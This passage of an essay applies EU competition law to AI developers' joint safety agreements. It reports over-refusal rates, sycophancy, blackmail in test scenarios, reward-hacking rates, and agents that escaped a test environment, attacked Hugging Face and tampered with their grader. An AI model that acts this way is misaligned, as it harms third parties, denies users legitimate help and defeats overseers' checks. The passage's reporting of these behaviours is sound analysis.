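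Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* traces the EU's definition of sustainability to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which date from 2015 and do not mention AI safety. Preventing some AI harms would still serve the goals. A model that discriminates against job applicants affects human rights, and a cyberattack on a power grid affects infrastructure. The goals are harder to connect to a model that escapes its developer's control.

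This uncertainty has limited importance because an objective gain can meet the first condition whether or not it is labelled a sustainability benefit. The label would mainly help developers use the soft safe harbour for standards, which does not cover release bans anyway.

### What joint testing has found

The best public evidence of what rivals gain from testing each other's models comes from an exercise that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in June and July 2025. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of these models were already on sale, and the testers used them through the companies' public APIs. Each company relaxed some of its external safety filters so that the other could see how the models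 themselves behaved.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An AI model played users in invented situations, and a model then scored the transcripts. The misuse tests used about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 longer ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to buy nuclear materials or plan attacks on sporting events, and a direct request was usually enough. The reasoning model o3 matched or beat Anthropic's own models on most tests, but it refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, against less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user.

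In a separate set of scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. The researchers had to modify these scenarios for the two models, so the figures can't be compared with those for the other models. They also warn that the absolute values of their conversation scores "are not meaningful" because the scores depend heavily on which situations they chose.

OpenAI (2025) tested resistance to jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 disguised versions. Its own reasoning models seemed to do better than the Claude models, but staff who checked the results by hand attributed most of the difference to mistakes by the automated grader. In tests of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, so they made few errors but were less useful. OpenAI also ran 13 staged situations 100 times each to see whether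 the models would deceive people, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

Rivals can clearly find faults in one another's models. But an improvement counts as a gain under Article 101(3) only if it results from the collaboration, and the evidence for that is thin here. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. It reported progress on several of them in GPT-5, which it launched in early August, and Anthropic reported progress on misuse in Claude Opus 4.1. Neither company said the exercise had caused these improvements. The clearest benefit they describe is learning about the limits of their own tests.

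The exercise covered only released models, so it also could not have prevented a dangerous launch. At most, it could speed up a repair or improve the next model. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of organising, and think publishing the test materials may scale better.

The companies have held talks on a second round, which The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed in September 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would get access to the other's commercial models and keep none of the data. According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, the deal would exclude unreleased models, and it was unclear whether the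 companies had finalised it.

Outside testing makes it harder to claim a large gain from testing between rivals, because only the faults that outsiders would have missed count. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements to open the company's systems to four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will have access to some models before their release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document in September pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Testing that would happen under that pledge anyway is not a gain from a later agreement.

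### What a better test score proves

Suppose the shared filter cuts a model's harmful-response rate on a standard test from 4% to 1%. This is decent evidence that the model resists that kind of prompt better, which is a feature of the product, like a tyre's resistance to punctures. It is much weaker evidence that the filter reduces harm in the world.

One reason is that attackers can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

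| Attempts | Chance of success at a 4% rate | Chance of success at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% |
| 50 | 87% | 39% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 87% |

The filter removes three quarters of the risk from someone who asks once, but only about an eighth from someone who tries 200 times. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can suspend the account of someone who keeps trying. But the people who could do the most damage are probably also the most persistent, and they can switch to a chatbot from outside the agreement or run an openly available model on their own computers.

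A score can also improve for the wrong reasons. Developers may have trained the model on the test prompts, a particular danger if the prompts come from a shared bank. The model may refuse more requests of all kinds, so developers should also report how often it refuses harmless ones. The automated grader may also be wrong, as OpenAI's manual check showed.

Researchers inside and outside the companies share these doubts. OpenAI warned that its 2025 results came from deliberately difficult settings and were not directly representative of real-world misbehaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from such results beyond the test settings. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt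 tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, since a user can change the context gradually over a long conversation.

Evidence from actual use would be more convincing. Developers could take random samples of real conversations from before and after they introduced the filter and count how many harmful requests got through. They would also need to compare their results with those of companies outside the agreement, because models may be getting safer everywhere. Independent measurements could help with that comparison. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes a tracker by the startup Gray Swan that rates models on 17 indicators. One indicator is how often a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, and the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini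 3.8 Flash. When companies differ this much, a good average among the members of an agreement is weak evidence that the agreement worked unless their results improved after they joined.

### When safety work also protects the companies

In April 2026 the press reported that frontier developers were sharing information about adversarial distillation, in which someone sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The new model gains some of the original's abilities without its developer paying for the research behind them.

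Sharing warnings about model copying could protect the public, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. A developer can refuse to help its own users write malware, but it can't control a copy that someone else runs. Still, the original's safeguards make it harder to collect the most dangerous answers. The copier mostly obtains general skills such as coding and reasoning, which have many harmless uses.

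The private benefit is more obvious. Blocking copiers protects expensive assets and keeps cheaper competitors away from the developers' customers. The developers could argue that they will invest less in new models if anyone can copy them, but this resembles the argument about profits and research that the Commission considers too indirect. The Commission does allow for investments that companies need time to recoup. However, each developer built its existing models alone, without any promise of joint protection, so the sharing did not cause that investment.

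To claim a gain for the public, developers would have to show that copies are more dangerous than the originals, for example by running the same harmful requests on both. General comparisons between open and closed models are not enough. Open models were generally more vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions in Gray Swan's tests, but the results don't link this weakness to distillation. The two models that did worst on cheating were closed.

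Developers may not need this proof if they share only the technical signs of mass copying and each decides alone which accounts to block. Social media platforms similarly warn one another about sellers of counterfeit goods, although a copier sells a product of its own. But if the developers agreed to refuse service to a named competitor, that would be a boycott, and protecting their own assets would not justify it.

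### The proof the four developers would need

If an authority did find that part (a), the shared prompt bank and filter, restricted competition, the developers would have a fairly simple case. They could show that the other three companies blocked an attack the day after one company reported it, when each had previously taken weeks to discover such attacks.

Part (b) needs much more. To defend the release ban under the first condition, the developers should have:

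1. A precise description of the faults that the test detects, and of why a model without them is a better product or a technical advance. "Preventing catastrophe" is too vague.
2. Records of each model that failed, what its developer then changed, and internal plans showing that it would otherwise have released the model with the fault.
3. Evidence that the test predicts behaviour in real use, from an independent grader and from prompts that the developers did not use in training.
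4. An estimate of the harmful answers avoided, after subtracting those that people get from other models instead.
5. The date when the benefit began, or a reasoned forecast of when it will begin.

The second and fourth items are likely to reduce the gain considerably. Suppose one of the developers wants to release a new model in March, but the model gives harmful answers to 5% of malicious requests, so it fails the test. The developer fixes the model and releases it in June with the rate down to 1.5%. If users send 100,000 malicious requests a month, the ban seems to have prevented 15,000 harmful answers over the three months.

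But people kept using the old model in the meantime. If its rate was 2%, it gave 6,000 harmful answers. Suppose that without the ban the developer would have noticed the fault itself and fixed it after a month. The new model would then have given 5,000 harmful answers in March and 1,500 in each of the next two months, for a total of 8,000, so the ban prevented 2,000. If the old model's rate had been 3%, it would have given 9,000, and the ban would have led to 1,000 more harmful answers.

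The developers would also have to keep this evidence up to date, because Article 101(3) protects an agreement only while it meets the conditions. If attackers switch to methods the test does not cover, the ban may keep delaying new models after the gain has disappeared.

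## Whether the companies had to act together

A shared filter or a release ban may make chatbots safer, but Article 101(3) does not excuse a restriction that the companies could reasonably have done without. This condition is called indispensability. The European Commission considers it before asking whether consumers get a fair share of the benefits, because it excludes unnecessary restrictions from that assessment.

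### How the test works

The companies must show that they reasonably needed the agreement as a whole, and then each restriction in it. A restriction passes this test if the gain would be significantly smaller, or significantly less likely, without it. The test for ancillary restraints is stricter, because a restriction passes only if the project would be impossible without it.

For the agreement as a whole, the question is whether some other practicable method would achieve as much while restricting competition less. The Commission does not expect companies to rule out every theoretical possibility, and says it will not second-guess their business judgment. But if a realistic alternative is fairly obvious, the companies have to explain why it would work significantly less well. AI developers would usually have to deal with four:

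- Acting alone: each developer installs the safeguard, or holds back its own model, without any promise from the others.
- A looser standard: the developers agree on a common test, but each decides for itself what to do about a bad result.
- An independent tester: an outside laboratory tests every model, so that competitors need not see each other's results or agree on what follows.
- Waiting for regulation: lawmakers impose the safeguard on everyone, including companies that would never sign an agreement.

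A single agreement can contain both necessary and unnecessary restrictions. In one of the Commission's examples, a maker of frozen pizzas gives its distribution in one country to a wholesaler with spare room in its trucks, which cuts distribution costs by 30%. The maker promises that its distributors elsewhere will not sell into that country at all. The Commission thinks the wholesaler probably needs protection from distributors who seek out customers there, since they would profit from its advertising, but probably not from those who only fill orders from customers who approach them.

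The Commission asks whether a particular term increases the gain from the collaboration. Companies sometimes argue instead that nobody would have signed without the term, but that is not enough. For example, if a developer refuses to share attack prompts until its rivals promise not to hire its researchers, its refusal does not make that promise necessary.

The test is also stricter for more severe restrictions, and hardcore restrictions rarely pass. If a restriction is necessary only for a limited time, the exemption lasts only for that time.

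### The race to the bottom

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out the main argument for necessity in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In a passage Felstead quotes, they call the race to the bottom on safety "a collective action problem".

A simple game shows how developers who each pursue their own interest can all end up worse off. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to install a costly safeguard. The numbers are their profits in arbitrary units, with A's first.

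| | B installs it | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A installs it | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each developer earns more without the safeguard, whatever the other does. If B installs it, A earns 4 by leaving it out and 3 by installing it. If B leaves it out, A earns 2 by doing the same and 1 by installing it alone. B faces the same payoffs, so neither installs the safeguard and each earns 2, although each would earn 3 if both installed it. Neither can bring about that better outcome alone, so an agreement is necessary.

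Now suppose that customers reward safety, so that a developer that installs the safeguard alone earns 4 and its careless rival earns 1.

| | B installs it | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A installs it | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| A does not | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Here, if B has the safeguard, A earns 3 by installing it and 1 by not installing it. If B does not have it, A earns 4 by installing it and 2 by not installing it. Both developers install it without communicating, so the agreement does not change what they do.

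The race can stop even if customers care less about safety than they do in the second table. Let *r* be the profit that moves from the careless developer to the careful one when only one of them has the safeguard. The careful one then earns 1 + *r* and the careless one 4 − *r*. Installing the safeguard pays against a careless rival if 1 + *r* > 2, and against a careful rival if 3 > 4 − *r*. Both conditions hold when *r* > 1. Since *r* is 0 in the first table and 3 in the second, the race stops a third of the way from the first to the second. Developers who claim that they need an agreement therefore have to show not just that customers care little about safety, but that they care too little to cover what the safeguard costs.

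The first table describes a price cartel just as well, which should make an authority suspicious. If "installs it" becomes "charges a high price", two sellers who both charge high prices earn 3 each, but each is tempted to undercut the other. So developers can't prove necessity by showing that competition reduced their profits. They have to show that it was preventing an objective gain of the kind the first condition requires.

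Even after they agree, each developer in the first table could earn 4 instead of 3 by secretly leaving the safeguard out. The agreement may therefore need a way to check compliance, but an outside auditor can do this without competitors inspecting one another. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also argue that cooperation becomes more likely when developers trust each other more and when a developer that cooperates alone has less to lose. Some ways of creating these conditions, such as outside audits and liability for accidents, are alternatives to a restrictive agreement.

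### Which game the developers are playing

Several of the developers' own documents fit the first table. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which sets rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

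Anthropic changed its rules more drastically. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but the third version, published in February 2026, dropped that binding commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A competition authority would find this distinction very useful, because an agreement to do something Anthropic has said it would do anyway is hard to call necessary.

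Senior staff at several leading developers also acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone in a July 2026 statement, which is cited in the Californian lawsuit over the alleged slowdown agreement, according to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*. The plaintiffs use the statement as evidence that the companies had begun to coordinate, but the companies could cite it to show that they needed to act together. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also argued that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could avoid a "race to the bottom", as Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

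All of this evidence comes from people who might benefit if the law allowed more coordination. The Irish beef processors also believed that competition was ruining their industry. Internal records would be much better evidence, especially if they showed that a developer had designed a safeguard, estimated how many customers the safeguard would drive away, and dropped it for that reason.

Other evidence fits the second table. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Holland & Knight writes that hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and that some tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. Without a pact with its competitors, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), slowed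 its wider development work, and stopped work on its next model, Astra, for a time.

This shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a costly delay alone. But OpenAI's reputation was already at risk when it slowed down, after a public accident that harmed another company. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a fault known only inside the company. The slowdown was also temporary, and OpenAI has since released Astra models.

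In a second example, which involved no accident at Anthropic, the company committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators continuing access to its systems, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match this, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). One company moved first and its rival followed, as expected from the second table. The plaintiffs in California see such public replies as part of an agreement, but a company may copy a safety measure for the same reason it copies a popular feature.

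Developers also spend money on safeguards that no rival has promised to match. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with filters against questions about making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though it had not yet established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Promises about spending are less reliable. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received close to that amount.

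The evidence probably looks mixed because developers' incentives differ from one safeguard to another. A filter costs a large developer little compared with its revenue, and it prevents embarrassing headlines. A developer that holds back a finished model for months gives up sales and perhaps its lead, while its customers see only that a rival has something better. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it kept many safeguards but removed its binding promise to pause. Developers therefore have a better argument that they need an agreement on delays than on filters, although an agreement on delays also restricts competition far more.

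### Whether competition itself reduces the risk

Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's executive vice-president in charge of competition, seems more optimistic about rivalry. Perlman's report of September 17, 2026 is headlined *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, though it opens with her concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. In a speech in New York on the same day, an extract of which the Commission published, she called antitrust enforcement the "first line of defence in keeping markets open and contestable". She also said she wanted to stop large technology companies from using their existing dominance to gain power in AI.

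There are good reasons to think competition can make AI safer. Customers who distrust one chatbot can switch to another, and this threat is stronger when they have several to choose from. Competitors also have an interest in finding and publicising each other's faults. Hua and Belfield cite the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused the data of millions of Facebook users, as an example of how badly irresponsible conduct can damage a company. And if developers use different models and safeguards, an attack that defeats one of them may fail against the rest.

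But Hua and Belfield also say that cooperation is "likely necessary" for companies to develop AI responsibly. The two views are compatible if *r* differs between risks. It may be well above 1 for the risk that a chatbot leaks users' private conversations and close to zero for the risk that it helps a stranger plan an attack.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that Felstead cites, also offers a theoretical reply to Ribera's view. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, where a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding more teams can increase the danger, and so can hostility between them. The danger also grows when the teams know more about each other's abilities, so sharing information about their progress may not be a safe alternative to a binding agreement. However, the model assumes that being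 first is enormously valuable. That may be true of an AI that can rapidly improve itself, but in the ordinary chatbot market several companies sell similar products and the leader changes often.

Not all of Ribera's colleagues share her view. The day before her speech, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament that the EU would bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace their work, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*. Another executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, doubted that a global slowdown was realistic, because somebody would always want to go faster. She preferred international agreement on safety standards, according to Infobae's *Bruselas no ve realista un acuerdo global para ralentizar el desarrollo* (2026).

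Virkkunen's objection is a serious problem for the necessity argument, even if the race is real. Suppose a third developer, C, stays outside the agreement between A and B. If customers move to C because it has no costly safeguard, A and B are both in the position of the lone installer in the first table. They have restricted competition between themselves without ending the race. An agreement that cannot produce the gain is not necessary for it, so developers would need to show that outsiders are too few, or too far behind, to undo the gain.

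### Safeguards that the law already requires

A legal duty can change the payoffs in the same way as demanding customers. In the first table, let *f* be the expected penalty for leaving out the safeguard, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A careless developer then earns 4 − *f* against a careful rival and 2 − *f* against a careless one. Once *f* is greater than 1, both developers install the safeguard without an agreement. If the chance of a fine is one in ten, the fine has to be more than 10.

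The European Commission holds that companies cannot call an agreement indispensable for complying with a duty the law already imposes on each of them, because the legislator has decided that each must comply individually. Huijts notes that the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models, test them against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. Developers who merely promise each other to do these things will have trouble showing that their promise is necessary. If they think a competitor is breaking the rules, they can complain to the regulator.

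An agreement can still be necessary if it achieves more than the law does. The Commission gives the example of a standard substantially higher than the legal one. It also accepts that an agreement may reach a legal goal sooner or more cheaply, if the law leaves companies room to agree on how to do so. Suppose a new law will require outside testing of every model from January 2028, and the four developers agree to begin in January 2027. They may be able to justify a binding promise for that year if each would otherwise have waited for the deadline. The promise should end when the law takes effect, because it will no longer be needed.

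Huijts also identifies a gap in the AI Act, which generally does not cover internal research models or tests done before a model goes on sale. The July incident falls largely into this gap, since roughly 95% of the escaped agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight. An agreement on how to contain models during testing would have a good case for necessity, because the law does not clearly require containment measures and customers cannot see whether a developer has taken them. It could also leave each company free to decide what to build and when to release it.

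Waiting for lawmakers to close the gap, as critics may suggest, is a realistic alternative only if a law is likely to take effect before the harm occurs. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. This is a fair objection to letting large developers decide which rules their smaller competitors must follow. The companies could partly address it by inviting smaller developers to take part and by letting the agreement expire when a law takes effect.

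### The prompts, the filter and the release ban

The necessity test gives a different answer for each piece of the four developers' agreement.

Sharing the prompts should easily pass the necessity test if anyone challenges it. Each developer sees only the attacks on its own chatbot, so none could assemble the whole collection alone, however much it spent. The Commission presumes that an agreement is necessary when the gain comes from combining complementary assets. Publishing the prompts would restrict competition less because every developer could use them, but attackers could use them too. The developers can therefore justify requiring members to keep a prompt secret until they have all fixed the weakness, but not forbidding members to share their own discoveries with a smaller competitor that keeps them equally secure.

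The jointly built filter is less certain to pass. Each of these companies can afford to build its own, as Anthropic did in 2025, so an authority could suggest that they share the prompts and train their filters separately. The companies would have to show that a joint filter catches more attacks, perhaps because their engineers know different techniques, or that it costs much less. They could also license the best existing filter to one another, which might restrict competition less. In another of its examples, the Commission accepts that a joint venture can be better than a licence when the companies' staff must learn from each other continuously. That may well be true of engineers who have to respond to new attacks every week.

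A term that required all four companies to use only the joint filter would almost certainly fail. It would not improve the filter, and it would reduce the gain, because an attacker who got past the filter would then have a way into all four chatbots.

The legal test is strictest for the release ban. The developers would need evidence that the race to the bottom affects this particular decision, and general statements about competitive pressure would not be enough. Each developer could announce its own release threshold, or they could adopt the common test without the ban and let an independent laboratory publish the results.

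This last alternative could have achieved most of what the ban did in the earlier example, where harmful answers over three months fell from 8,000 to 6,000. Suppose the laboratory publishes the bad result and the developer still releases the model in March, but the publicity makes it fix the fault in half a month instead of a month. Half a month at a 5% rate produces 2,500 harmful answers, and two and a half months at 1.5% produce 3,750, for a total of 6,250. Publication would then prevent 1,750 of the 2,000 harmful answers that the ban prevented, and only the other 250 could justify the ban. If publicity made no difference to the developer, all 2,000 would count.

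One of the Commission's examples is encouraging for the developers. In it, washing machine makers covering almost the whole market agree to stop selling their least efficient models, and the Commission thinks this is probably lawful under Article 101(3). The makers had first tried advertising campaigns, but studies showed that these failed because many buyers found it hard to weigh lower future bills against a higher price today. The Commission accepted that a label or another campaign would not have achieved the same result.

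The four developers would have a much stronger case if they had a similar history. They could run the common test for a year with published results and no ban, and record what each company did with any model that failed. If every developer fixed its models before release, that would show the ban is unnecessary. If one released a faulty model because a rival was about to launch, and customers did not seem to mind, the developers would have evidence that the ban is needed, which they now lack. They might not be able to wait a year if a fault could help someone cause mass deaths, but then the ban should cover only faults of that kind.

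The companies would also have to justify the details of the ban on release. The test needs a pass mark, but a developer that fails does not need to tell its competitors, since an independent laboratory can check the repair and clear the model. Competitors do not need a vote on whether the repair is good enough, which would let them delay a rival's product. The ban does not need to cover further training, because the developer may have to train the model more to fix it.

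## Whether consumers receive a fair share of the benefit

Even if the four developers prove that their release ban makes chatbots safer, and that they could not have achieved this without the ban, they must still show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. Otherwise companies could improve a product together and then raise its price by more than the improvement is worth.

### How much is a fair share

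Under the European Commission's standard, consumers as a group must be no worse off than they would have been without the agreement. If the agreement raises prices, better quality or some other benefit must fully make up for the increase. The companies may keep whatever is left, and consumers don't need a share of every gain.

The more an agreement restricts competition, the larger the benefit must be. If the restriction is slight and the gains are large, the Commission normally skips the detailed calculation of whether consumers receive a fair share. That would help defend the shared prompt bank if anyone challenged it, but it would not help defend the release ban.

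Cost savings count only if customers benefit from them, usually through lower prices. The Commission relies on the standard economic result that companies set prices according to the costs that rise with each extra sale and largely ignore fixed costs, which stay the same however much they sell. The joint search for attacks in the earlier example saves a fixed cost, so it gives the developers no direct reason to charge less. A filter that used less computing power per conversation would give them a reason to lower prices, but the effect may be small. In the Commission's illustration, a 6% saving on a third of the costs that determine the price lowers the price by at most 2%. How much of a saving reaches customers also depends on competition from the remaining rivals.

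Most safety collaborations will therefore have to rely on better quality. The Commission gives the example of two tyre makers that cooperate and bring a much safer tyre to market three years early, but also gain enough market power to raise prices by 5%. It thinks the early access probably outweighs the higher price, and reaches that view without any calculation. A shared filter could fit this pattern if it protected users sooner. A release ban makes users wait longer for a new model, so the extra safety has to outweigh the delay.

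Benefits may arrive later than costs, but they then count for less, because €100 next year is worth less than €100 today. The Commission wants companies to discount future gains at a rate that reflects inflation and lost interest. Suppose an agreement costs users €120 million a year from the start and brings them €170 million a year from the second year. After three years they have paid €360 million and received €340 million. After four years they have paid €480 million and received €510 million, but discounting at 4% a year cuts the surplus from €30 million to about €19 million. Promising to end the agreement when a law replaces it helps developers prove that the agreement is necessary, but if the law arrives after three years, users in this example will have lost money.

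### Who counts as a consumer

The Commission counts every direct or indirect user of the product as a consumer, including businesses. For AI models, consumers include chatbot subscribers, a bank that builds its customer service on a developer's model, and the bank's customers who use that service. A patient whose hospital shuts down because somebody used a chatbot to write malware is not a consumer in this sense unless the patient also uses the product.

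Some users can lose from a lawful agreement. In the European Court of Justice's *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), Spanish lenders shared a register of their customers' debts and missed payments. An association of bank customers objected, partly because some applicants would pay higher interest or get no loan at all. The Court replied that the test is the overall effect on consumers in the relevant markets, not the effect on each of them. It said the register could keep people from borrowing too much and make more credit available overall, but left the Spanish courts to decide whether this was enough. By the same reasoning, an agreement on a safety filter can meet this condition even if the filter refuses a toxicologist's legitimate questions, but the assessment must include the toxicologist's loss.

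Making up for one group's loss with another group's gain is harder. The Commission decision that led to the British suit against Mastercard concerned a fee that a shop's bank pays to the cardholder's bank on each card payment. Shops bore the cost through higher charges, while the card companies argued that cardholders benefited. In *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014), the European Court of Justice held that benefits to cardholders could not justify the fee by themselves when nobody had shown that shops gained anything appreciable from it. If shops had gained something appreciable, even too little to cover their loss, the Court would have allowed the banks to count the cardholders' gains as well.

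The Court was applying the first condition of Article 101(3), but its reasoning is equally relevant to whether consumers receive a fair share. Developers should first show that their own users get an appreciable benefit. The judgment gives them little help with benefits to the rest of the public, because it concerned cardholders and shops, who use the same payment system, whereas a hospital patient may benefit from a safer chatbot without using it.

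### Three kinds of benefit

In its 2023 Guidelines, the Commission distinguishes three kinds of benefit that can compensate consumers. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* (2023) summarises them.

*Individual use value* is the benefit a buyer gets from using the product. A chatbot has more of it if it makes up fewer drug doses or better protects private conversations.

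*Individual non-use value* is what buyers are willing to pay for a product's effect on others. The Commission's example is a washing liquid that people choose because it pollutes the water less, although it cleans no better. A subscriber might pay a little more for a chatbot that refuses to help strangers plan attacks. Companies need evidence of this willingness to pay, usually from a survey.

*Collective benefits* reach people whether or not they buy the product or care about the issue. If a safeguard prevents a cyberattack on a power grid, everyone in the area benefits.

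Collective benefits count only if they are significant, as Morrison Foerster's *Legal certainty for companies* (2023) notes, and if the people who benefit include, or substantially overlap with, the consumers in the market. The companies must prove the overlap, and they can count only the part of the benefit that reaches those consumers. In the Commission's examples, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit counts. Europeans who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton mostly live far from the fields where farmers use less water and fewer chemicals, so the benefit to the land does not count for them.

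Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* adds that an agreement will usually have to cover much of the market to produce any collective benefits. But developers restrict more competition as they cover more of the market.

The Commission published its draft in March 2022. Many critics thought it too cautious, but the Commission kept its position on benefits outside the market, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The New Sustainability Chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (2023). Bellis (2023) welcomed the new chapter but complained that the Commission is still suspicious of agreements that may raise prices.

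AI safety fits this scheme badly. Safer models give users some protection, but much of the harm that developers want to prevent would fall on people who buy nothing from them. The problem is worst for the most serious risks. A subscriber, for example, gets almost no direct benefit from a safeguard against biological weapons.

Whether the overlap helps depends on who the victims would be. An engineered epidemic would threaten chatbot users about as much as everyone else, so their share of the benefit would roughly match their share of the population. If criminals use cloned voices mainly to cheat elderly people who have never used a chatbot, the users' share would be much smaller. Developers would have to make this comparison for each harm they claim to reduce.

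The same benefit should not be counted twice. A subscriber who says in a survey that a safer chatbot is worth an extra 15 cents a month may already be thinking of a lower risk of an epidemic. Adding a share of the collective benefit to that figure would then exaggerate the gain.

### Washing machines

The Commission's example of manufacturers who stop selling inefficient washing machines closely resembles a real case, usually called CECED after the manufacturers' association. The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) exempted an agreement between companies that eventually covered about 95% of the European market. The companies had promised to stop making and importing most machines in the four least efficient energy classes, which accounted for 10–11% of sales in 1997 but 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995.

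The Commission accepted that prices would probably rise. Improving a machine enough to stay on the market would cost between €6.30 and €60, or 1.2% to 11.5% of the average selling price. But buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often they washed and the price of electricity. Since the average machine lasted 12 years, buyers would save money overall, even without counting the environmental benefits.

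The Commission then valued the avoided pollution at €41–61 per tonne of carbon dioxide, €4,000–7,000 per tonne of sulphur dioxide and €3,000–5,000 per tonne of nitrous oxide. The manufacturers expected the agreement to cut these emissions by 3.5 million, 17,000 and 6,000 tonnes respectively by 2010, a reduction worth roughly €230–360 million at those prices. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase costs. It added that these benefits would give users a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing.

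This last remark is the Commission's most generous statement on collective benefits. Its later Guidelines are stricter, but the case would probably pass under them too. If the benefits to society are seven times the cost, buyers need only about 14% of them to break even. Buyers and the public were also nearly the same people, since between 77% and 96% of households owned a washing machine, depending on the country.

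AI developers have no comparable figures. A safer model does not lower its users' electricity bills, and there is no official price for a harmful answer. Developers may find it easier to use the method the Dutch competition authority applied in a case about chicken, because it needs only the opinions of buyers.

### Chicken

Dutch farmers, meat companies and supermarkets agreed on better living conditions for chickens under the name "Chicken of Tomorrow". The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. The supermarkets, which sold 95% of the chicken Dutch consumers bought, would stop selling ordinary chicken. In *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*, the Dutch competition authority (ACM) said that this restricted competition too much.

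Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?* explains how the authority reached its decision in January 2015. The authority asked more than 1,600 people to choose between invented chicken products that differed in price and in the birds' living conditions. Someone who prefers the better chicken at €10 a kilo to the ordinary one at €8 values the improvement at €2 a kilo or more. From many such choices, economists estimated that consumers would pay an average of €0.82 a kilo extra, mostly for animal welfare. The new standards would cost €1.46 a kilo, and the authority assumed that shops would pass on all of it. Consumers would therefore lose €0.64 on every kilo.

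Later events support the authority's doubts about whether the agreement was needed. The companies never carried it out, but ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* found that virtually all chicken on sale came from birds with better lives than the agreement would have given them.

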